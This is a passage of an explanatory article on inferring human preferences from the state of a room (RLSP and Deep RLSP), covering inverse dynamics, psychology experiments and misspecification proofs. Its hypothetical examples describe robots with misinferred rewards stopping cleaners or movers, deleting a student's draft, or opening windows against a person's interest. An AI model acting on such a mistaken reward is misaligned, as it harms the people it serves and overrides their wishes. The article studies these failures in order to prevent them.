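Lindner and Shah found it "quite hard" to train good enough inverse models and said this might be a barrier to practical use. Each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so small errors build up. The simulated pasts looked reasonable for up to ten steps, which is half a second of the cheetah's motion. At horizons of up to 30 steps, the errors were much larger and the results were worse. Lindner and Shah suspect that the balancing cheetah sometimes fell over because of the short horizon, since the training didn't deal with longer stretches of time.

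Several attempts to improve the models failed. When the researchers replaced the simulator with learned forward dynamics, the rewards and policies worked inside the learned model but not in the environment itself. Updating the features during training made some results much worse, because the other models had trained on the old features. In their account for a general audience, Lindner and Shah said that their simple approach to features and models was unlikely to work in much bigger environments or on real robots, though they expected progress elsewhere in the field to help.

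Simulating backwards is also harder in principle when different pasts lead to the same present. If a ball is lying still on Alice's carpet, we can't tell how fast it was rolling a minute ago. An inverse model can then give at best a range of possible pasts, and the range widens with each step back.

### What came after

Nobody appears to have published a direct successor to Deep RLSP by November 2026, so its results are still the main evidence on sampling the past to infer a reward. Those results are five years old and relied on neural networks much older than today's. Researchers have since improved some of the parts the method needs, mostly for other purposes.

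The closest technical advance comes from *LeHami* (Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun, 2026), which trains a model on videos of simulated physical systems to run both forward and backward in time. The model is built so that two different states can never merge into one. On two kinds of pendulum, it recovered earlier angles about as accurately as it predicted later ones, and did clearly better than chance for up to 20 steps. But it had a record of every action. Alice's robot has no such record, so Deep RLSP has to guess her actions as well as the earlier states. The model also cannot follow systems with strong friction, such as the many household objects that slide to a stop, because different pasts can then lead to the same state.

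*SkyJEPA* (2026) suggests a possible way to reduce accumulating errors. For quadrotors, errors built up much less when the model predicted a learned encoding of the state than when it predicted the state directly. Deep RLSP's inverse dynamics model predicted the raw state, so the same change might help it, but the quadrotor tests only covered prediction forwards in time, and Deep RLSP has to predict backwards.

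Other researchers have trained models to predict earlier states for purposes other than learning what people want. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained one on an agent's recorded experience in reverse order, then used it to show people what the world would have had to look like for the agent to act as they expected. In *Σ-LeWM* (2026), a backward model helps train a robot's forward model but isn't used when the robot acts. Predicting earlier states is different from "inverse dynamics", which usually means working out which action led from one known state to another. According to the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), many effective world models leave out inverse dynamics.

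In *Time-Reversed Imaging*, Bacca, Conteras and colleagues (2026) recorded 100 real scenes in which someone sat down, touched or moved an object, or spilled a liquid, and tried to reconstruct the event from the traces it left. An ordinary photograph is compatible with an unlimited number of past events. Traces such as heat left on a chair, or skin oil visible under ultraviolet light, narrow them down for as long as they last. The recordings cover about three minutes. The method produces a description and a picture of what happened, but does not infer why. Household robots such as the one in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) infer preferences from where a person has put things, without simulating how the things got there.

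## Try it on real rooms: what people and machines infer

The tests of RLSP and Deep RLSP used simulated humans. Psychologists have studied whether real people draw similar conclusions from what others leave behind, and roboticists have built systems that learn from how real people fill their shelves and cupboards. The psychological evidence suggests people reconstruct what someone did, whereas the robots mostly learn where things go.

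### Crumbs on the floor

A visitor who finds an unattended reception desk with a chewed pencil, a half-finished crossword and a phone on it can guess that the receptionist was restless, had little to do and will be back soon. *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022) proposes that people make such guesses by working out what someone probably did and then considering which goals would explain it.

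They tested this in a much simpler room, a grid of 7 by 7 squares with possible goals in three corners, up to three doors, and a pile of cookie crumbs. Forty American adults looked at 23 of these rooms and used sliders to rate how likely it was that the person who dropped the crumbs had been heading for each goal. If a room had several doors, they also rated how likely it was that the person had come in through each one.

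The researchers compared the ratings with a model that works out the probability of a door $d$ and a goal $g$ from the observed state:

$$P(d, g \mid s_0) \propto P(d, g) \sum_{\tau} P(s_0 \mid \tau)\, P(\tau \mid d, g)$$

Here $\tau$ is a path through the room. $P(\tau \mid d, g)$ describes how people walk, with nearly all the probability on the shortest routes. $P(s_0 \mid \tau)$ describes how walking leaves traces. The person is equally likely to drop the crumbs anywhere on the path, so this term is one divided by the path's length if the path crosses the crumbs, and zero if it doesn't. Suppose two of the goals are 4 and 8 steps from the door, and the only sensible path to each crosses the crumbs. The nearer goal is then twice as probable, because a longer path has more places where the crumbs could have fallen.

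Like RLSP, the model sums over every past that could have produced the present. It uses the crumbs only as evidence of where the person walked, so it never infers that anyone wanted them on the floor. The simpler method in the Deep RLSP tests rewards a robot for making the world resemble the observed state, which would give the robot a reason to keep the crumbs there.

The model's probabilities closely matched people's average ratings, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Lopez-Brau and colleagues also used a second model to predict the choice of goal from surface features, such as the distance from the crumbs to each goal and the number of doors. They trained this model on the participants' own answers, but its correlation was only 0.49.

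The researchers asked another 40 people to draw a path, because a close match doesn't prove that people imagine one. The drawn paths were on average about 17,000 times more probable under the model than under a walker who moves at random without turning back. This is weak evidence, since almost any sensible path would be more probable under the model. The doors and goals of the drawn paths also predicted the first group's ratings, with a correlation of 0.89, which is stronger evidence. Each person drew only one path per room, but together the drawings reproduced the first group's uncertainty.

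In a third experiment, 40 people saw 15 rooms with two piles of crumbs and judged whether one or two people had been there. The correlation between their judgments and the model's fell to 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.91). People had the most trouble when one answer was somewhat more likely than the other, so that they had to weigh one set of possible paths against another.

These experiments gave participants much of the information that Alice's robot would have to work out. Participants learned from the instructions that someone had been in the room, had walked straight to a goal, and had only three possible goals. The results show that people can reason backwards accurately when they have a good model of what happened, but they don't show how well people find such a model in a cluttered kitchen.

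### Fewer samples and harder puzzles

Lopez-Brau and colleagues computed their model's predictions by simulating walks from the doors and discarding those that missed the crumbs. According to *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, this took more than 300,000 simulated walks per goal, even in such a small room. People answer much faster, so they probably don't do anything similar.

The more efficient method in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* comes from computer graphics. Rendering software traces light backwards from the camera, because much of the light leaving a lamp never reaches it. Similarly, the new method starts at the observed state and samples one path forwards to a possible goal and another backwards into the past, so every sample includes the observed state.

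At each backward step, the method is more likely to pick earlier states that would probably have led to the current one, then adjusts the sample's weight to correct for this. A weighted coin toss determines whether it goes back another step. A second adjustment keeps the average correct even though every simulated past eventually ends.

The researchers compared the method's conclusions with people's in three settings, with 200 participants in each experiment. The first was the room with three goals, and the second added locked doors and keys. In the third, a fire alarm had interrupted someone spelling a word with six lettered blocks, and participants had to guess the word and which blocks the person had touched. The method's conclusions correlated strongly with the participants' in all three settings, including the third, where the word was unfinished.

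Ten samples per goal were enough for the simple room. An error of 0 means the same probabilities as a much longer run, and 1 means no overlap with them. With two possible doors, the average error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for ten samples of the older method. With the blocks, it was 0.36, compared with 0.99 for the older method. That is a great improvement, but it still puts about a third of the probability in the wrong place.

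The method has to evaluate every possible goal separately, which is feasible for three gems but not for everything Alice might want in her home. For a simulated pole on a moving cart, the researchers also had to train a neural network to run the physics backwards, as Lindner and Shah did for Deep RLSP.

### When a trace has a natural cause

People leave crumbs and stack blocks, but much of what a robot finds in a home has natural causes, like the dust on the vase. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), in *Traces of Our Past*, review evidence that people take such causes into account. Even infants associate creating order with an agent. But if a force such as gravity could have produced the order, people's tendency to infer an agent can disappear or even reverse, so in effect they apply the effort test without being told to.

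Small mistakes can be evidence too. When people search a display, they find a slightly crooked tower of blocks faster and more accurately than a perfectly aligned one, probably because the crooked tower looks like a person built it.

Children also reason about how traces arise. Lifting an upturned cup of rice will probably leave grains behind, while lifting a cup that covers a few large stones may leave nothing. A clean table is therefore evidence that nobody moved the rice, but it is only weak evidence about the stones. In *What happened here?* (2021), children had to work out which of two bowls someone had disturbed. They used the traces they found, and when there were none, they considered how hard it would have been to hide them.

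Pelz, Schulz and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *The Signature of All Things*, found that four- to six-year-olds could look at a still picture and infer what someone had known. One kind of picture shows a dresser with drawers left open in a pattern that suggests whether the person knew where to look or had to search.

These judgements depend on more than similarity. If two people build toy railways with the same pointless bend, children and adults tend to conclude that one copied the other. If an obstacle makes the bend the efficient route, the tracks look just as similar, but the match is much weaker evidence of copying because efficient builders would probably have chosen that route independently.

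Understanding both objects and other minds may not be enough to make such inferences. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for different predators, yet they fail to infer from a fresh python track that a python is in the nearby bush. They also fail to infer a leopard from a gazelle carcass in a tree, even after seeing the evidence and the predator together. Lopez-Brau and colleagues suggest that combining physical and social knowledge may be a separate ability.

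### Objects that people leave as messages

A broom across a doorway is easy to move, but most people would use another door. Lopez-Brau (2023), in *The Social Representation of the Physical World*, presents work with Julian Jara-Ettinger on why such weak barriers succeed. In their model, a person choosing an action $a$ considers its reward, its cost, and what the person who placed the object seems to want:

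$$U(a) = R(a) - C(a) + \phi\, P(\text{the placer wants } a)$$

The number $\phi$ (phi) measures how cooperative the person is. Suppose someone prefers the blocked door by 3 points and moving the broom costs 1, so the blocked door leads by 2. If the broom indicates a 90% chance that its owner wants people to use the other door, and $\phi$ is 10, the last term adds 9 points to the other door and 1 to the blocked door, so the person now prefers the other door by 6 points.

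At $\phi = 0$, people understand what the owner wants but ignore it, and at negative values they act against it. The parameter therefore serves the same function as the normative premise in the vase argument.

In the main experiment, 80 Americans looked at 27 maps of a farm where a farmer had put one, two or three boulders in front of some pomegranate trees. Half of the participants were told that passing hikers would think the boulders were a natural obstacle, and the other half were told that hikers would know someone had put them there. Both groups judged how much the farmer expected hikers to want pomegranates, and the second group also judged how cooperative the farmer expected hikers to be.

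If hikers would recognise the boulders as deliberate, a single boulder suggested that the farmer expected them to understand and cooperate, while three suggested that the farmer expected them to want the fruit badly and ignore a request. The model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.97, and 0.98 in a repeat of the study. The correlation fell to 0.29 when the model left out the hiker's effort in getting round the boulders, but only to 0.91 when it left out the farmer's effort in moving them. In this setting, people paid more attention to the hiker's inconvenience than to the farmer's work.

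The farm maps could not show whether people would recognise a message, because the instructions had already explained what the farmer wanted. Two later experiments used everyday objects with no agreed meaning, such as a plant, a hat or a pile of books. When 80 people saw one door with the object in the way and another with it to the side, 72.5% thought the object in the way was more likely to be a message. Another 160 people saw one door with an object and one without, and judged whether someone wanted them to use or avoid the door with the object. When the object was in the doorway, 87.5% said to avoid it, compared with 60% when it stood beside the doorway, a result not clearly different from guessing. Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger also found that the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon, could infer the meaning of an object's placement without an existing convention.

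RLSP would misread a broom like this because it assumes Alice never expects anyone to interpret what she leaves. If she put a broom across a door, RLSP might infer that she slightly likes having brooms in doorways, because placing it took so little effort. But she made little effort because she expected others to understand, so she may care far more about keeping people out than that effort suggests.

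People don't need to repeat this reasoning each time. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe how someone can work out an object's meaning once and then remember it as an association. Learned regularities are quick and often right, so it can be reasonable for a robot to rely on them. But such a robot will have difficulty with a familiar object in an unfamiliar role, such as the ironing board that one resident used to reserve a parking space.

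### Robots that learn where things go

Most household robots that learn from arrangements have a narrower task than Alice's robot. They have to put away new objects where a particular person would want them. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, created a test of this task called PARSEC. They hired 72 people online, and each person arranged six sets of household objects in one of 15 settings, including pantries, fridges, bathroom cabinets, bedroom dressers and display shelves. The researchers then removed different objects from these 432 arrangements to make about 110,000 puzzles, in which a robot has to put the missing objects back where the person had put them.

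The robot receives text instead of pictures: a label for each of the 93 kinds of object, and the type and position of each surface, such as "top-right shelf". It may also receive earlier arrangements by the same person, as well as the current, partly filled one.

Ramachandruni and Chernova's own system, ContextSortLM, combines the two with a language model:

1. The language model writes a set of rules for each earlier arrangement.
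2. It merges these into one structured list, which can give several acceptable places for the same kind of object. Someone may keep mugs on either of two shelves, for example.
3. The system writes the current arrangement as lines of computer code, each placing one object on a surface. It adds the list of preferences and asks the language model to continue the code with the new objects.

Each score below is the share of new objects that a system put on the same surface as the person did. Unfamiliar settings are of a type the system had not trained on.

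| System | Earlier arrangements | Current arrangement | Language model | Familiar settings | Unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | Several | Yes | GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| APRICOT-NonInteractive | Several | Yes | GPT-4 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| TidyBot-Random | One | No | GPT-4 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| ConSOR | None | Yes | None | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| CF | Several | No | None | 0.28 | 0.28 |
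| NeatNet | Several | No | None | 0.28 | Not tested |
| CF+ | Several | Yes | None | 0.23 | Not tested |

The three GPT-4 systems have the same score in both columns because they did not train on these data at all.

The results only weakly support Ramachandruni and Chernova's conclusion that combining earlier and current arrangements works best. CF+ also combines them and came last, while the top three methods all use GPT-4. TidyBot-Random saw only one earlier arrangement, so its lower score may come from having less evidence about the past. ContextSortLM also had the lowest average error when the shelves were empty and it had no current arrangement to use. The clearest finding is that a language model's general knowledge helps a great deal. The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so newer models may well score higher.

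An exact match is also a strict standard, since a person may be happy with more than one result. The researchers asked 108 people to study a person's earlier arrangements and judge four systems' attempts at 36 puzzles. In settings with several types of surface, the raters called ContextSortLM's result a perfect match in 61% of responses, against 7% for APRICOT-NonInteractive, which tended to crowd similar objects together. With identical shelves, APRICOT-NonInteractive was slightly ahead. When the raters ranked the results, few of the differences between systems were statistically significant. The raters tolerated most variations but objected when a system put irrelevant objects in places with a special purpose, such as a fridge's vegetable drawer.

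Several of these systems use the past, but only as a set of earlier snapshots. They have no model of how an object reached its shelf, how much effort that took, or where it would have ended up if nobody had cared. ContextSortLM is sensitive to stray objects, and Ramachandruni and Chernova give the example of a coffee mug left at random in the fridge. A robot using the effort test would need to know how often people absent-mindedly leave a mug there while reaching for the milk.

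PARSEC largely avoids this problem because its participants placed every object on purpose. In a real home, some objects are where Alice wants them and others are where she dropped them. The test also gives the robot only objects to put away, so the test can't measure whether the robot would recognise something it should leave alone, like the vase.

It is also less informative about new homes than the last column of the table suggests. Even when a setting is new to the system, the person's earlier arrangements always come from that same setting, so the system never had to apply someone's preferences from one kitchen to another. A robot new to Alice's home has no earlier arrangements to use, so its position is closest to that of ConSOR, which scored 0.31 to 0.37 from the current arrangement alone.

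### Why the mug is near the kettle

Knowing that Alice keeps her mugs near the kettle because she uses them every morning still helps if she moves house, when knowing that they go on the left-hand shelf may be useless. Fashae and colleagues propose four considerations that can serve as reasons of this kind: space, convenience, related objects and other people's expectations.

Sixty-three people arranged objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room, first from scratch and then by changing an existing layout. After each task, they rated their satisfaction and answered 12 questions about how they had decided. People who gave more weight to fitting the space or keeping related items together tended to be more satisfied. Those who emphasised convenience also tended to be more satisfied, but the link was weaker. There was no statistically clear link between satisfaction and the weight people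 gave to what others would expect.

Participants arranged the same objects very differently. The average overlap between two people's layouts was 0.27, measured as the number of placements they shared divided by the number of distinct placements either made. With ten objects each, two people agreed on only about four placements, or about five in the kitchen. A robot that learns one standard layout would therefore disappoint many people.

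Fashae and colleagues then turned each consideration into a score and built a planner that maximises a weighted sum of the four. This has the same form as Alice's reward function, but the weights come from a person's questionnaire answers instead of an inference from the room. The score for convenience is

$$f = 1 - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \frac{u_i}{u_{\max}} - \alpha_i \right)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of objects, $u_i$ is how often someone uses object $i$, $u_{\max}$ is the figure for the most-used object, and $\alpha_i$ is how easy it is to reach the place where the object is, from 0 to 1. The score is highest when the most-used objects are easiest to reach. It treats a rarely used object in a handy place as just as bad as a daily one that is hard to reach. A mug that Alice uses more than anything else, on a shelf with accessibility 0.2, adds 0.64 to the sum. So does a fondue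 set that she uses a fifth as often if it is on an open worktop with accessibility 1. Most people would probably mind the first more.

The researchers tested the planner on only four participants, chosen to represent different sets of priorities. It matched 8 and 9 out of 10 placements for the two in the kitchen, and 6 and 4 out of 10 for the two in the living room. That is better than the agreement between two typical participants, but with so few people the effect of the weights can't be separated from the effect of the room. The researchers also didn't compare the planner with a simpler method, such as giving everybody the most popular layout. It made some mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, such as putting crackers in the fridge and, for both people in the living room, a throw pillow in a decorative bowl.

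The scores describe why someone might choose a place, so this planner is closer to a model of effort than the systems in PARSEC are. Putting a mug within reach, for example, saves Alice a little work every morning. But the researchers used participants' placements in the first task to estimate how often people use each object and how easy each place is to reach. They then tested the planner in the same two rooms, so much of its success may come from copying common layouts. Testing whether the reasons transfer would require a robot to learn Alice's priorities in one kitchen and put her things away in another, where the kettle is on the other side and there is no left-hand shelf.

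## Check whether the state reflects what a person wanted

A robot can apply Alice's priorities in a new kitchen only if her old kitchen reflected them. The methods so far assume that it did, apart from random mistakes. But the robot may misunderstand why the kitchen looks the way it does. Alice may be halfway through a plan, lack the time or money to arrange things as she would like, or have changed her mind. She may also make the same mistake every time. These problems can arise even if Alice lives alone, and other people's wishes can complicate matters further.

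### Dust, cliffs and a weak shelf

Shah describes a robot that can tell a dusty vase from a clean one but does not know that dust settles by itself. When this robot finds a dusty vase, it infers that Alice actively wants the vase to be dusty. It might then stop a cleaner from wiping the vase.

The size of the error depends on how likely the robot thinks dust is to settle without Alice's help. Call this probability $q$, and suppose the robot assumes that Alice had a single step in which she could either sprinkle dust on the vase or leave it alone. With a standard normal prior, RLSP's best weight on dust is about 0.40 for $q = 0$, 0.08 for $q = 0.5$ and 0.003 for $q = 0.9$. A robot that only slightly underestimates how fast dust settles gets almost the right answer, at least in this simple case.

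A robot with no model of how the world changes could still look for patterns in the world and preserve them. If it saw many intact vases and no broken ones, it would keep vases intact. But Shah points out that it might also stop people from putting warning signs near cliffs, because most cliffs don't have one. A robot that knows signs never appear by themselves would infer that someone put each one there. Even a few signs would then be good evidence that people want them, while a cliff without one is simply in its natural state.

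Shah's view that a capable AI system should be able to learn the dynamics is a good answer to the dust problem, since any system that has learned about housework will have learned that dust settles. But RLSP also needs local facts, such as how often an indifferent person would bump into this vase, or whether Alice has been on holiday. A system has to learn those by studying her home. Shah has said that slight errors in RLSP's dynamics, features or list of possible actions would cause big errors in the inferred reward. He guessed that inverse reinforcement learning from long recordings of people's behaviour would be less fragile.

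Knowing the true dynamics can even make the inference worse. RLSP uses one set of dynamics both for what happened and for what Alice expected to happen. Suppose she has put her best vase on a shelf that she thinks is sturdy but that is about to give way. A robot that doesn't know the shelf is weak will correctly infer that she wants to keep the vase, but one that knows, and assumes she knows too, may infer that she doesn't mind losing it.

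The robot therefore needs to know what Alice believes as well as what is true. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. If the observer already knows Ben hates anchovies, a mistake is the better explanation. But behaviour may not reveal what a person believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much an agent's behaviour leaves undetermined about both its reward and its model of the world.

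### Boxes in the living room

In Shah's example, a robot arrives the day before Alice moves house and finds her living room full of boxes. The boxes pass the effort test, because somebody had to pack them, so the robot infers that Alice wants a lot of moving boxes in her living room. A robot with that reward would have a reason to stop the movers from taking them away.

The error comes from RLSP's finite horizon, which ends Alice's plan when the robot arrives. Suppose packing takes away 5 points and having her things in the new flat adds 20. Packing leaves her 15 points better off if her plan includes tomorrow. But if it ends today, she loses the 5 points and never gains the 20, so RLSP can explain the packing only by giving the boxes themselves a positive weight.

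RLSP took this assumption from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It is more reasonable there because the observer watches a demonstration, which usually ends when the task is done. Shah says there was no good reason to apply it to a room. The team noticed the mistake when the work was nearly finished and kept the finite version because it had worked well enough.

If the robot allowed for Alice's plan to continue after it arrives, as the method in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* does, it would not need to explain the boxes as something she likes. It would still have to work out her goal, since the boxes would look much the same if she were clearing out her cupboards or had just moved in. To distinguish these cases, the robot would probably learn more from the date on her lease than from a closer look at the boxes.

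The boxes are a means, but RLSP has inferred a reward that values them as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which even slightly confusing the two causes severe misalignment, meaning that an agent that optimises the confused reward performs badly by the true one. A small positive weight on boxes could therefore do more harm than its size suggests, because collecting boxes may be the easiest way for a robot to maximise its total reward.

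### Too busy, or no longer interested

In Lindner and Shah's example, Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. If RLSP's model of his life leaves out his work, Bob appears to have had plenty of free time and chosen not to clean. RLSP would then infer that he doesn't care about tidiness, or even that he likes the mess.

Adding the work to the model corrects this. Suppose cleaning his room would take Bob an hour of work, which he counts as a loss of 10 points, and a tidy room is worth 8 points to him. He rightly leaves the mess. But a robot with nothing better to do might be able to clean the room with a loss to him of only 1 point, which would leave Bob 7 points better off. So the fact that Bob left the mess is a poor reason for the robot not to help. To learn more, the robot could look at what Bob does with the room when he has a free week, or ask him.

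Other objects reflect what a person used to want but no longer does. A treadmill in Alice's bedroom may date from a resolution she made five years ago. RLSP assumes that her weights stayed the same for the whole horizon, so it would treat the treadmill as evidence of what she wants today. If there is a 10% chance each year that she loses interest for good, and the treadmill stays where it is either way, the chance that she still wants to run on it is $0.9^5$, about 59%.

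The vase doesn't have this problem, because Alice provides fresh evidence each time she walks round it. A robot could therefore give more weight to things that need regular care than to things that stay in place without it. It could also check for dust, since a thick layer on the treadmill shows that nobody has used it for months.

Alice's behaviour may also change because she is learning, even if her goals stay the same. Her cupboards may contain gadgets she bought before she knew how to cook. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier work on modelling human error assumed that a person's policy stays fixed. The paper instead studies how to learn the reward of someone whose policy is still improving.

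### An Alice who always fails

In all these cases, Alice acts sensibly given her beliefs, available time and plans. But people also make systematic mistakes, and the robot cannot tell which of Alice's actions were mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how serious this problem is in principle.

They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer who sees the policy $\pi$ has to find a pair that produces it:

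$$p(R) = \pi$$

For every reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, so behaviour alone rules out no reward at all. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three pairs that always fit:

- The person is indifferent to reward. Her planner produces $\pi$ whatever she wants, and her reward can be zero everywhere.
- The person is perfectly rational, and her reward is 1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 for anything else.
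- The person is perfectly anti-rational. Her planner always picks the action with the lowest reward, and her reward is −1 for doing what she does and 0 for anything else.

The same trick works on the correct pair. Reversing both the planner and the reward describes a person who wants the opposite of what the real person wants, and who is exactly as bad at getting it as the real person is good at getting what she wants.

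In the two-step example with the intact vase, RLSP's best weight on a broken vase was −0.73. An Alice with this weight leaves the vase intact with a probability of about 51%. So does an Alice who wants it broken, with a weight of +0.73, but whose planner is reversed. A third Alice walks round the vase out of habit, whatever she wants. She always leaves it intact, so she fits the evidence better than the other two, but we can't infer her wishes from her behaviour.

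Armstrong and Mindermann show that the ambiguity remains even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation would not help. This makes it worse than the ambiguity between avoiding a vase and liking carpets, which a robot can reduce by watching Alice in different rooms. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that, whatever policy the robot follows, there is a reward function compatible with Alice's behaviour under which the robot loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

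When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. With a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward, any pair that fits produces the person's whole policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs above take programs only slightly longer than the policy's, so they are close to the simplest possible. Reversing the correct pair takes only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the correct one.

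The correct pair is probably more complex than the three degenerate ones, because it has to record how and when the person goes wrong. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. The whole argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent a language that describes the correct pair with a single character.

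An example from poker makes opposite wishes seem less contrived. A woman has a full house, kings over tens, and will lose only if her opponent, Bob, holds the other two tens. She calls. If she wants to win money, she may have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold those cards. But she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and his confident play may have convinced her that he does hold them. These two possible rewards are exact opposites, and calling makes sense under both. Seeing how she reached her decision would show which reward she has, but neither her action nor the state of the table reveals her reasoning.

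Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge one another's wishes all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. The vase argument's psychological premise, that people act imperfectly to bring about what they want, is one such assumption. Their result shows that a robot cannot learn this premise by watching Alice for longer, so someone has to supply it.

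### Describe the mistakes, or learn them

That premise rules out the Alice who always fails, but leaves open how imperfectly people act. One way to address this is to tell the robot about particular biases. Researchers have built inference methods that allow for short-sightedness, attitudes to risk and hyperbolic discounting, which is the tendency to give too much weight to what is immediately available. Someone with this bias may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when day 30 arrives.

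A method that assumes the wrong bias can badly misjudge what a person wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated how long the work would take. An observer who attributes the student's behavior to hyperbolic discounting instead may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant with that belief might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

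They instead learned the planner from data. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments, and tried two further assumptions separately. Under the first, the observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks, so it can learn the person's biases there and use them to infer rewards in the other tasks. Under the second, the person is close to optimal, so the learned planner starts out optimal and then adjusts to fit the person's behaviour.

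The tests used simulated people in random gridworlds of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. Some of the people were short-sighted, some were overconfident or underconfident about whether their moves would succeed, and some were hyperbolic discounters. Each type, and an optimal planner, had a consistent version and a noisy one. The planner was a neural network in every method except one, which used exact calculation and assumed near-optimal behaviour. The scores below show how much of the available reward a perfect planner obtained by following the inferred reward, averaged over the types:

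| Method | Consistent people | Noisy people | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that people are optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assume that people are Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learn the biases, with some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learn the biases, starting from an optimal planner | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learn the biases with neither assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal people | 96% | 48% | 72% |

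The fifth row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's result in practice. Without an assumption connecting behaviour to wishes, the method found planners and rewards that together fitted the behaviour, but the rewards were useless on their own.

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong model, but the researchers concluded that this gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. Their results support that conclusion only for consistent people. With noisy people, the exact planner did far worse than either learning method because it modeled their choices as nearly perfect.

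These methods also need far more evidence than a room provides. They learned from 8,000 policies, each covering a complete gridworld, while RLSP uses a single state. A robot could not learn Alice's biases from her living room, so it would need to start with a model of human error.

Shah later became more sympathetic to the Boltzmann model. In an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, he said that a good model has to give every action a decent probability and better actions a higher one, and that the Boltzmann model does both. But the model treats mistakes as random. If a person makes the same mistake every time, either the same error keeps happening by chance or the person wanted the result, and the second explanation will usually be more probable under the model.

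Shah gave the example of someone who eats cake. A system might infer that this person doesn't care about living a long life. Filan objected that the same person also wears a seat belt. Shah replied that a system that assumes people act optimally could explain both. It might conclude that the person doesn't want to die in an accident but doesn't mind dying of whatever cake causes. With enough distinctions like this, it can explain any inconsistency as a preference.

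Errors can also be informative if the robot knows what kind they are. In one example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole with one reward above and another below. A rational person would move away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the robot can't learn from the move which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. But a robot that assumed this person was rational would misjudge how much they valued the reward.

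### When the model is only slightly wrong

No model of Alice will be perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far a person can depart from each of the standard models before the inference fails, assuming unlimited data.

A model that treats people as perfectly optimal tolerates no departure from that assumption. The Boltzmann model tolerates quite a lot. If the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often, the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. Ranking all policies correctly requires the person to be exactly Boltzmann-rational, although the robot can be wrong about β. The maximum causal entropy model, which RLSP uses, tolerates more error than the optimal model and less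 than the Boltzmann model. None of the three tolerates an error in the dynamics or in the rate at which the person discounts later rewards.

These results require an exact match. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that slightly wrong dynamics can lead to more than slightly wrong conclusions, contrary to what they had expected. They measured the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1. For a very wide class of models, an arbitrarily small error in the dynamics can produce a difference of about 0.5. If we picture the two rewards as arrows, a difference of 0.5 means they point 60 degrees apart, where 180 degrees would mean exact opposites.

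An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. When Alice opens a window, there is a 10% chance that the wind knocks over the vase, but the robot thinks the chance is 11%. She opens the window about half the time, because she doesn't care either way. The robot could explain this with a reward of −8,900 points if the vase falls and +1,100 if it stays up. At 11%, these average zero. At the true 10%, they average +100, so a robot with this reward would open windows at every opportunity. Multiplying both numbers by a thousand would explain Alice's behaviour equally well and make the error a thousand times larger.

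Skalse and Abate also proved that rewards far apart on their scale can produce almost identical behaviour. Someone who very slightly likes carpets walks nearly the same routes as someone who very slightly dislikes them. This may be a less serious problem than it sounds, because the scale ignores how strong a preference is. Mistaking a slight liking for a slight dislike counts as complete disagreement, even if the person would hardly notice the consequences.

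How much of this applies to RLSP depends on its features and its prior. The window example needs huge rewards that cancel out, which a Gaussian prior makes very improbable. It also needs separate weights for a vase that falls and one that survives an open window. The error in the dust example shrank smoothly as the robot's dynamics improved because, with only one feature, no rewards could cancel out. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid their negative results, but warn that the true reward must be among those that remain.

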